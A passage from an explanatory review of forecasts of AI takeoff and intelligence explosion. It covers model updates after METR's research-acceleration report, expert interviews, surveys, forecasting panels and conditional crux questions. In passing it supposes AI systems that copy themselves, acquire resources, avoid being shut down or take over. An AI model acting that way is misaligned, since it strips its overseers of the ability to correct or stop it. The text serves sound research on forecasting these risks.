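Part of the April change came from Kokotajlo lowering his estimate of what the Automated Coder milestone requires. He had thought an Automated Coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80 percent of the time, but he cut the task length to one year because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

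In its August update, the AI Futures Project responded to the criticism of time horizons by adding two other ways to estimate how capable an Automated Coder has to be. One uses coding uplift, and the other extends the relationship between AI's capability and the leading company's revenue. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the methods differ only in how they estimate the required capability. They share the rest of the model, including how AI speeds up research.

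The group has also compared events with *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that events were moving at 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later 75 percent. In August the estimate became 70 to 90 percent, depending on the method of averaging. In the story, Chinese models were about six months behind the leader by mid-2026, and the actual gap was about seven months. China also combined its AI projects into one national effort in the story, but this had not happened. AI's contribution to software research lagged much further behind the story than most other measures did, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of its starting level.

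Three months later, METR's report implied that actual progress was ahead of the scenario on nearly the same measure. Either AI's contribution grew very quickly in the second half of 2026, or at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

The December corrections fixed real mistakes that had made AI's early contribution larger in the old model. If METR is right, the story that Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote alongside the faulty model came closer to the acceleration of November 2026 than the corrected model did. This shows that fixing parts of a model doesn't guarantee a better forecast, though it doesn't vindicate the old model, which may have been right for the wrong reasons.

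### Keeping only the runs that match

After the December 2025 post, one of the model's authors told a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog that he was eager for real data on how much AI speeds up research, to compare with the model's predictions. METR reported some in November 2026, and Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7-fold acceleration from it. Fewer than 4 percent of the model's runs had reached that figure, even with Kokotajlo's August settings.

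They then updated their forecast by keeping only the simulation runs that matched METR's estimate, without changing the model or its ranges. This calculates a conditional probability by counting. If 300 of 10,000 runs match the evidence and 240 of those produce a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, the probability of that event given the evidence is 80 percent. The matching runs tend to have high values for AI's usefulness in research, so the evidence also changes the forecast for every later stage.

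The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in the surviving runs was February 2027, three months after the forecasters published. They compared this date with the results of several simpler methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep the runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
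| Extend the growing effect of each capability gain on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The filtered date comes later if the runs must also match an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026. Most runs that reached 1.7 in November were below 1.2 in May, so they were climbing faster than runs that match both values. The February date therefore depends heavily on using only the November observation, which doesn't determine how fast a run is climbing.

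The surviving runs can also be checked on AI's research taste, which in the typical run already matched that of a leading company's median researcher in September 2026. This has some support from early P-Zero Research results cited by Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, in which Anthropic's Opus 5 model matched human experts' taste on tasks with verifiable answers. But METR found that AI still depends on people for the most important parts of training, which require judgement that is harder to verify.

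*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) divides research taste into two skills. One is choosing small experiments whose results hold up at large scale, which AI can practise because it can measure the results. The other is knowing whether a measured gain is useful in practice. The paper forecasts that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in June 2027 if both skills improve at the AI Futures Project's rate, and in February 2029 if the second, harder skill improves a sixth as fast. The AI Futures Model treats taste as one skill, so filtering its runs can't show what happens if the two improve at different rates.

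### Explaining the miss

When an event happens that a model gave less than a 4 percent chance, the model may be wrong, the evidence may be wrong, or an unlikely event may have occurred. Filtering the runs to match the evidence only allows for the last explanation, because the surviving runs all come from the same model.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a forecaster was 90 percent sure of the model in August. Under the model, a report like METR's had a 4 percent chance. If something was wrong with the model or the measurement, the chance was 40 percent. The relative weights are 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 for bad luck and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for an error, so the forecaster should now think an error slightly more likely than not. The filtered dates don't account for the possibility of such an error.

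Lifland and colleagues looked for errors by changing both the inputs and the structure of the model, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading candidates for an error concerns coding by AI that is close to the level of an Automated Coder.

The starting pace may also have been too low. The August model assumed AI was gaining 15 points a year on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the forecast, METR's chart shows Anthropic's models gaining about 15 points a year on Anthropic's version of the index before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards. If the two scales are comparable, Anthropic's unreleased models were already improving faster than the August model assumed.

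Tadepalli questions the evidence, or at least how much of the acceleration METR attributes to AI. METR did not rule out faster growth in computing power for experiments as a partial cause. He calculates that doubling the usual growth rate of this compute would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. He thinks such growth is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips.

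He also doubts that researchers have become several times as fast. Under the model he uses, a sevenfold speed-up implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its AI. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their team's staff to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. That figure excludes what GPT-5.2 already contributed, so the full speed-up from AI must be larger, but it would have to be much larger to reach seven times.

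If he is right, a filter set at 1.7 keeps the wrong runs. At the bottom of METR's plausible range, total acceleration is 1.3 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, so AI-driven acceleration is only 1.24. The forecasters could allow for this by weighting each run according to how well it fits METR's whole range, rather than keeping or discarding it based on the central estimate.

### Updating one link at a time

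In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion about an explosion from the same report. He separates two questions that the AI Futures Model covers together: how soon AI will automate AI research, and whether progress will then keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips. He thinks the report is strong evidence that automation is closer than he had believed. On the second question, he considers three links in the feedback loop.

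| Link | His view after METR's report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More capable AI provides more research labour | Much stronger | Labour rose a great deal for only about two years' worth of normal progress |
| More research labour provides more total research effort | Slightly stronger | Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, but a limit at several times today's pace is still possible |
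| More research effort produces more capable AI | A bit stronger | Some of the acceleration came from progress being easier than expected |

To illustrate why this leaves him uncertain, we can give each link a strength, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1 percent. The loop accelerates if the three strengths multiply to more than 1. With made-up numbers, the product might have been 1 × 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 before the report and 1.4 × 0.55 × 1.7 ≈ 1.3 after it. But if chips for experiments later became so scarce that the middle link fell to 0.35, the product would drop to about 0.83. METR's report covers a period in which Anthropic kept adding chips, so it provides little evidence about how strong that link would be without more chips. Davidson concludes that an explosion is more likely than he had thought but "far from inevitable".

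Estimates for the links also constrain one another. Someone who doubts that AI provided much extra labour has to explain the faster progress in some other way. They should usually conclude that research effort is more productive than expected, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew faster than usual. Tadepalli thinks experiment compute did grow faster than usual.

Filtering handles these connections automatically, but it also relies on connections that the forecasters assumed. In the December 2025 model, 17 percent of all runs had an explosion at least as sharp as the one in the *AI 2027* model. Among runs that produced a superhuman coder in 2027, the figure was 35 percent. The forecasters built the model on the assumption that AI which improves quickly at coding tends to improve quickly at research taste too, so evidence of fast progress in coding raised the odds of an explosion before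 anyone had measured taste. Davidson has to give a reason for each change, which makes it easier to see where someone disagrees with him. But he attaches no probability or date to his conclusion, so nobody can grade it the way the AI Futures Project grades its own.

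## What experts forecast and which premises they think matter most

Most detailed forecasts of takeoff come from a small group of people who build models of it or criticise those models. Interviews, surveys and forecasting panels include a wider group. These can show which of the five steps people disagree about and what evidence would reduce the disagreement, though they can't show who is right.

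### What 25 researchers said

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI research, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, what companies would do with such AI, and which risks and rules mattered most.

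Most of them agreed about the automation step, and seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then handles parts of research projects, and finally runs whole projects. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having them to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones.

The 25 interviewees were less sure about returns and compute. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Limited computing power came up in 11 interviews and a shortage of good data in five. Yet 20 interviewees called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so at least 11 of them had also given reasons to doubt explosive growth. These views are compatible because the most common worries,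 that automation would make other AI risks worse and that society would adapt too slowly, don't depend on explosive growth.

Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. Participants explained the split in several ways. People at the companies have watched old objections fail, and their leaders encourage them to discuss the subject. Academics work in a culture that rewards scepticism, and one said that raising the topic risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Academics who expect automated research also tend to leave for the companies, and the companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate. Only the failure of old objections gives an outsider a reason to trust one group more than the other.

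The counts are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general think. The interviewers found some of the 182 people they invited by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement, so the sample probably over-represents people with strong views about it. The interviews also took place a year before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

The most useful answers were about evidence. Twenty-two interviews covered milestones that would change the participant's mind or show that progress was speeding up. They included AI that can:

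- write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake;
- complete tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours;
- train a small language model almost entirely by itself;
- make AI researchers ten times as productive;
- judge research ideas well in a field it has not trained on;
- invent a new method for the later stages of training and show that it works on a fairly large model.

Coding was the most popular milestone, and AI has made a lot of progress towards it. Claude now writes a large majority of Anthropic's code. This has not persuaded sceptics, because they already expected AI to take over coding and doubted the later steps. If Cotra's estimate is right, AI has also reached the tenfold gain in productivity. The last two milestones are better tests because they concern research judgement, which people still disagree about.

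Outsiders might not see when AI becomes capable of research. Of the 20 participants with a clear view, half expected companies to keep such AI for their own use, and only a fifth expected a public release.

### A much larger survey

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked about an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. About half of those who answered gave the argument at least roughly even odds of being broadly correct. This judgement concerns only what would follow such automation, so someone could agree with the argument and still think the automation is a century away.

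The survey's forecasts also depended heavily on how the question was worded. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but it didn't reach 50% until 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation, although the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues, quoted by Convergence Analysis, warn that these experts are "not accurate forecasters" across the range of questions in the survey.

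### What forecasting panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from a panel that includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In April and May 2026, the Institute asked when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as AI on the market that beats nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of human labour.

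The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that such AI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a 50 percent chance that it would arrive by 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5). The overall chance by 2039 is about 20 percent.

In November, by contrast, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The definitions differ, and METR's report on Anthropic came out between the two forecasts, but these factors probably explain only a small part of the large gap.

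The panel's forecasts are moving in the same direction, though slowly. Its members rate AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The experts also disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

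The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, originally misreported one result. The Institute had asked panellists what share of them would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23 percent, which the announcement reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. But a panellist could have answered 23 percent while being certain that progress would be moderate, if they expected 23 percent of the panel to wrongly call it rapid. The Institute corrected the announcement after critics explained the mistake.

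### How accurate the forecasters have been

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By the time it published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Both groups had greatly underestimated AI progress.

| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
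|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and typical individuals in both did no better than a simple rule that extended past trends. People who did well on these questions were about as worried about long-term risks as people who did badly. Many of the questions weren't about AI, so this doesn't rule out that a good record on AI questions is a sign of good long-term judgement.

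Some later forecasts have also been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from late 2025. The median expert expected the best score on a hard coding test to reach 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, although a reader pointed out that this meant solving just five of 15 problems.

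Forecasters have done better over short periods on familiar tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. The median was 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, a test of hacking skills, partly because some people didn't extend the existing trend. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that forecasters underestimated how much AI companies' revenue would grow and overestimated public attention to AI.

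This record is a reason to move the panels' dates earlier, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an intelligence explosion will happen. Extending a trend works well while the trend continues, and the dispute about returns is about whether progress will become faster than the trend.

### Using conditional questions to find a crux

Conditional questions can show why two people disagree, which their forecasts alone don't. Each person estimates how likely an outcome would be if some earlier event happened. If their forecasts are far apart now but would be close together after the event, the event is a crux for them. If the forecasts would still be far apart, their main disagreement is about something else, often a later step.

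The Forecasting Research Institute arranges forecasting questions into conditional trees. An interviewer starts with a distant outcome, such as an AI catastrophe by 2100, and asks an expert which event in the next few years would most change its probability. The expert then imagines that this event has happened and names the next event that would change the probability most. Other forecasters can put probabilities on the resulting branches.

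In a small pilot with the Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters conditional questions about automated AI research. The main question was whether AI would improve as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, measured by effective compute.

| | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
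| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% | 12 points |
| The same, if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% | 2.5 points |

If AI succeeded at open-ended, month-long projects, most of the disagreement would therefore disappear, almost entirely because the superforecasters would change their minds. A high score on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take people about a day, would change little, because many participants already expected one by 2027. The participants also considered a case in which a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the experts among them thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, but some superforecasters were still much more sceptical. Their doubts must be about returns or compute, since the question already assumes automation.

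The two groups were much further apart on the power step. They estimated the chances of four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. The superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5 percent, while the experts' were above 18 percent. Both groups raised their estimates when asked to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap did not close.

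Their written reasons help explain this. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had reached human level in every area, but the superforecasters were split on that. The superforecasters also expected technical and physical barriers, or people stepping in, to prevent the extreme events. METR warns that some of the medians are fragile because the sample was tiny and answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

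In 2023 the Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it, mostly AI experts. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and proposing questions they might disagree on. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from about 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' stayed at about 0.1 percent.

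The best short-term crux they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even knowing the answer would have closed only a small part of the gap between the two groups. The groups were much closer about the next thousand years, for which both gave a substantial probability of some extremely bad outcome from AI. Part of their disagreement was therefore about how quickly AI would change the world.

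According to Convergence Analysis, experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also failed to agree about AI risk after months of debate, even though they had incentives to persuade one another.

For a newer survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a large panel gave forecasts assuming either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. The median expert gave a 2 percent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100 if progress was slow, and 10 percent if it was rapid, so the speed of progress matters a great deal to these experts. But most of them don't expect such a catastrophe even if progress is rapid, partly because some think smaller disasters would prompt governments to act first.

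The panel also gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because Anthropic had already released them.

AI may make it easier to ask many conditional questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and lists conditional forecasts as one of the remaining challenges. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) already publishes weekly AI-generated estimates of catastrophic risk, some of which assume faster or slower progress. Conditional forecasts are hard to grade because, if the condition never comes true, nobody learns whether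 the forecast was right.

### Which evidence is worth having

Conditional forecasts can also help people decide what to study. Suppose a forecaster gives the first step of a chain a 90 percent chance, and the second a 30 percent chance if the first holds. The chance that both hold is then 27 percent. Confirming the first step would raise it only to 30 percent, while confirming that the second holds if the first does would raise it to 90 percent.

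A study might also refute a step, and the forecaster doesn't know the result in advance. The average change takes both results into account.

| What the study settles | Total if confirmed | Total if refuted | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 90% step | 30% (9 chances in 10) | 0% (1 in 10) | 5.4 points |
| The 30% step | 90% (3 in 10) | 0% (7 in 10) | 37.8 points |

Economists call the benefit of learning something before making a decision the value of information. Suppose a government will slow AI development only if the total exceeds 50 percent. The first study can't raise the total above 50 percent, so it has no value for this decision, while the second has a 30 percent chance of changing what the government does. A result can also come too late to be useful, because the clearest evidence about the power step, for example, might be a disaster.

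People with different beliefs should want different studies. Someone who puts 30 percent on the automation premise and 90 percent on the returns premise will learn most from records of AI running research projects, and someone with the opposite numbers will learn most from measurements of returns. When people have to choose evidence together, it makes sense to start with the question they disagree about most. Carlsmith's reviewers, for instance, gave probabilities from 0.1 to 90 percent that it would be hard to build safe AI that people would still want to use. The question also has to be answerable. The time-horizon input can move the AI Futures Model's date by 21 years, but Kwa doubts that anyone can settle its value.

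### Scenarios without probabilities

Some planners prefer not to estimate probabilities. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wrote the scenarios in *Advanced AI Possible Futures* for policymakers. The group began with 25 factors and kept nine, each framed as a yes-or-no question. They include whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast, whether anyone knows how to align AI that is too capable for people to check, whether one developer is at least a year ahead, and whether the major powers have signed a binding safety agreement.

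Nine such questions have 2^9, or 512, possible sets of answers. The group discarded sets that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. For example, it assumed that the United States and China would not enter an all-out AI race unless AI could greatly speed up AI research, which alone rules out a quarter of the 512. It sorted the remaining sets into about ten stories, which it later revised with the help of 20 outside experts. The stories belong to five families: a plateau in progress, steady progress led by big companies, diplomacy, an arms race and a takeoff.

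The group decided against assigning likelihoods to the scenarios because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that might lead there. Policymakers can use the scenarios to check whether a plan would fail badly in any of them. But deciding which futures deserve the most money from a limited budget requires at least a rough idea of which are likelier.

Even a planner who avoids stating probabilities in effect assigns one near zero when discarding a combination as implausible. But planners may omit a combination for other reasons. The group left out futures in which powerful AI is freely available and nobody misuses it on a large scale, and said this was not because they were unlikely. Convergence Analysis suggests combining scenarios with forecasts, using the scenarios to help choose which questions to forecast.

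### When people forget the "if"

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, warns about a pattern of argument he saw in debates on nanotechnology and human enhancement. A writer begins with a technology that might one day exist, then moves to a consequence that demands attention now, which makes the remote possibility seem inevitable. For example, it is legitimate to say that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. But some advocates treat anyone who doubts that research will conquer ageing as complicit in murder. Nordmann also argues that people have a limited supply of ethical concern and shouldn't use it on incredible futures.

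Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) apply this criticism to AI. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none properly discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and politics. They add that numerical probabilities can make speculation seem objective.

It is a mistake to quote a conditional probability as if it were the overall probability. Suppose AI has a 40 percent chance of automating AI research, and a 20 percent chance of taking over if it does. The overall chance of a takeover by this route is 8 percent.

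But this is a reason to examine the condition, not to ignore the scenario. Nordmann contrasts his examples with warnings about climate change, which lead people to ask whether current trends will continue and whether anyone can stop them. Recent work on takeoff addresses the same kind of question about chips, returns and measured speed-ups. Bareis and colleagues missed most of it because they searched two academic databases in September 2024, while research groups and companies usually publish this work themselves. An 8 percent chance of losing control of the world would also deserve a good deal of attention, even if that chance is conditional.

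### What would change each camp's mind

Few people in this debate have said publicly what would change their minds, so the last column of the table is mostly inferred from their arguments.

| Camp | Step it thinks decisive | Finding that should change its mind |
|---|---|---|
| People who expect a software intelligence explosion, such as Kokotajlo | Returns | AI does nearly all of a company's research, but progress settles at a steady pace or speeds up only when the company adds chips |
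| People who expect growth in chips and the economy to drive takeoff, such as Besiroglu | Compute | One company's progress keeps accelerating for a year or more with the same stock of chips |
| Sceptics who stress rising difficulty, such as Thorstad and Naam | Returns | Several doublings of software efficiency in a row each take less time than the last, without faster growth in staff or chips |
| Sceptics who stress experiments, such as Ho and Whitfill | Compute | A hundred times as much AI labour on a fixed computing budget makes progress many times faster, and the new methods work in the largest training runs |
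| Supporters of the "normal technology" view, such as Narayanan and Kapoor | Automation and power | AI runs research from question to result without people and progress speeds up sharply, or organisations hand it important decisions within a few years |
| Superforecasters in METR's pilot | Power | A large acceleration in AI quickly leads to extreme changes in energy use or a disaster on the scale of COVID |
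| People who fear an AI takeover, such as Soares | Power, together with alignment | Alignment methods keep working as AI becomes much more capable, including in tests designed to make them fail |
| Supporters of a negotiated slowdown, such as Lifland | Non-intervention | Inspectors can't detect large secret projects, so a slowdown would mainly help whoever cheats |
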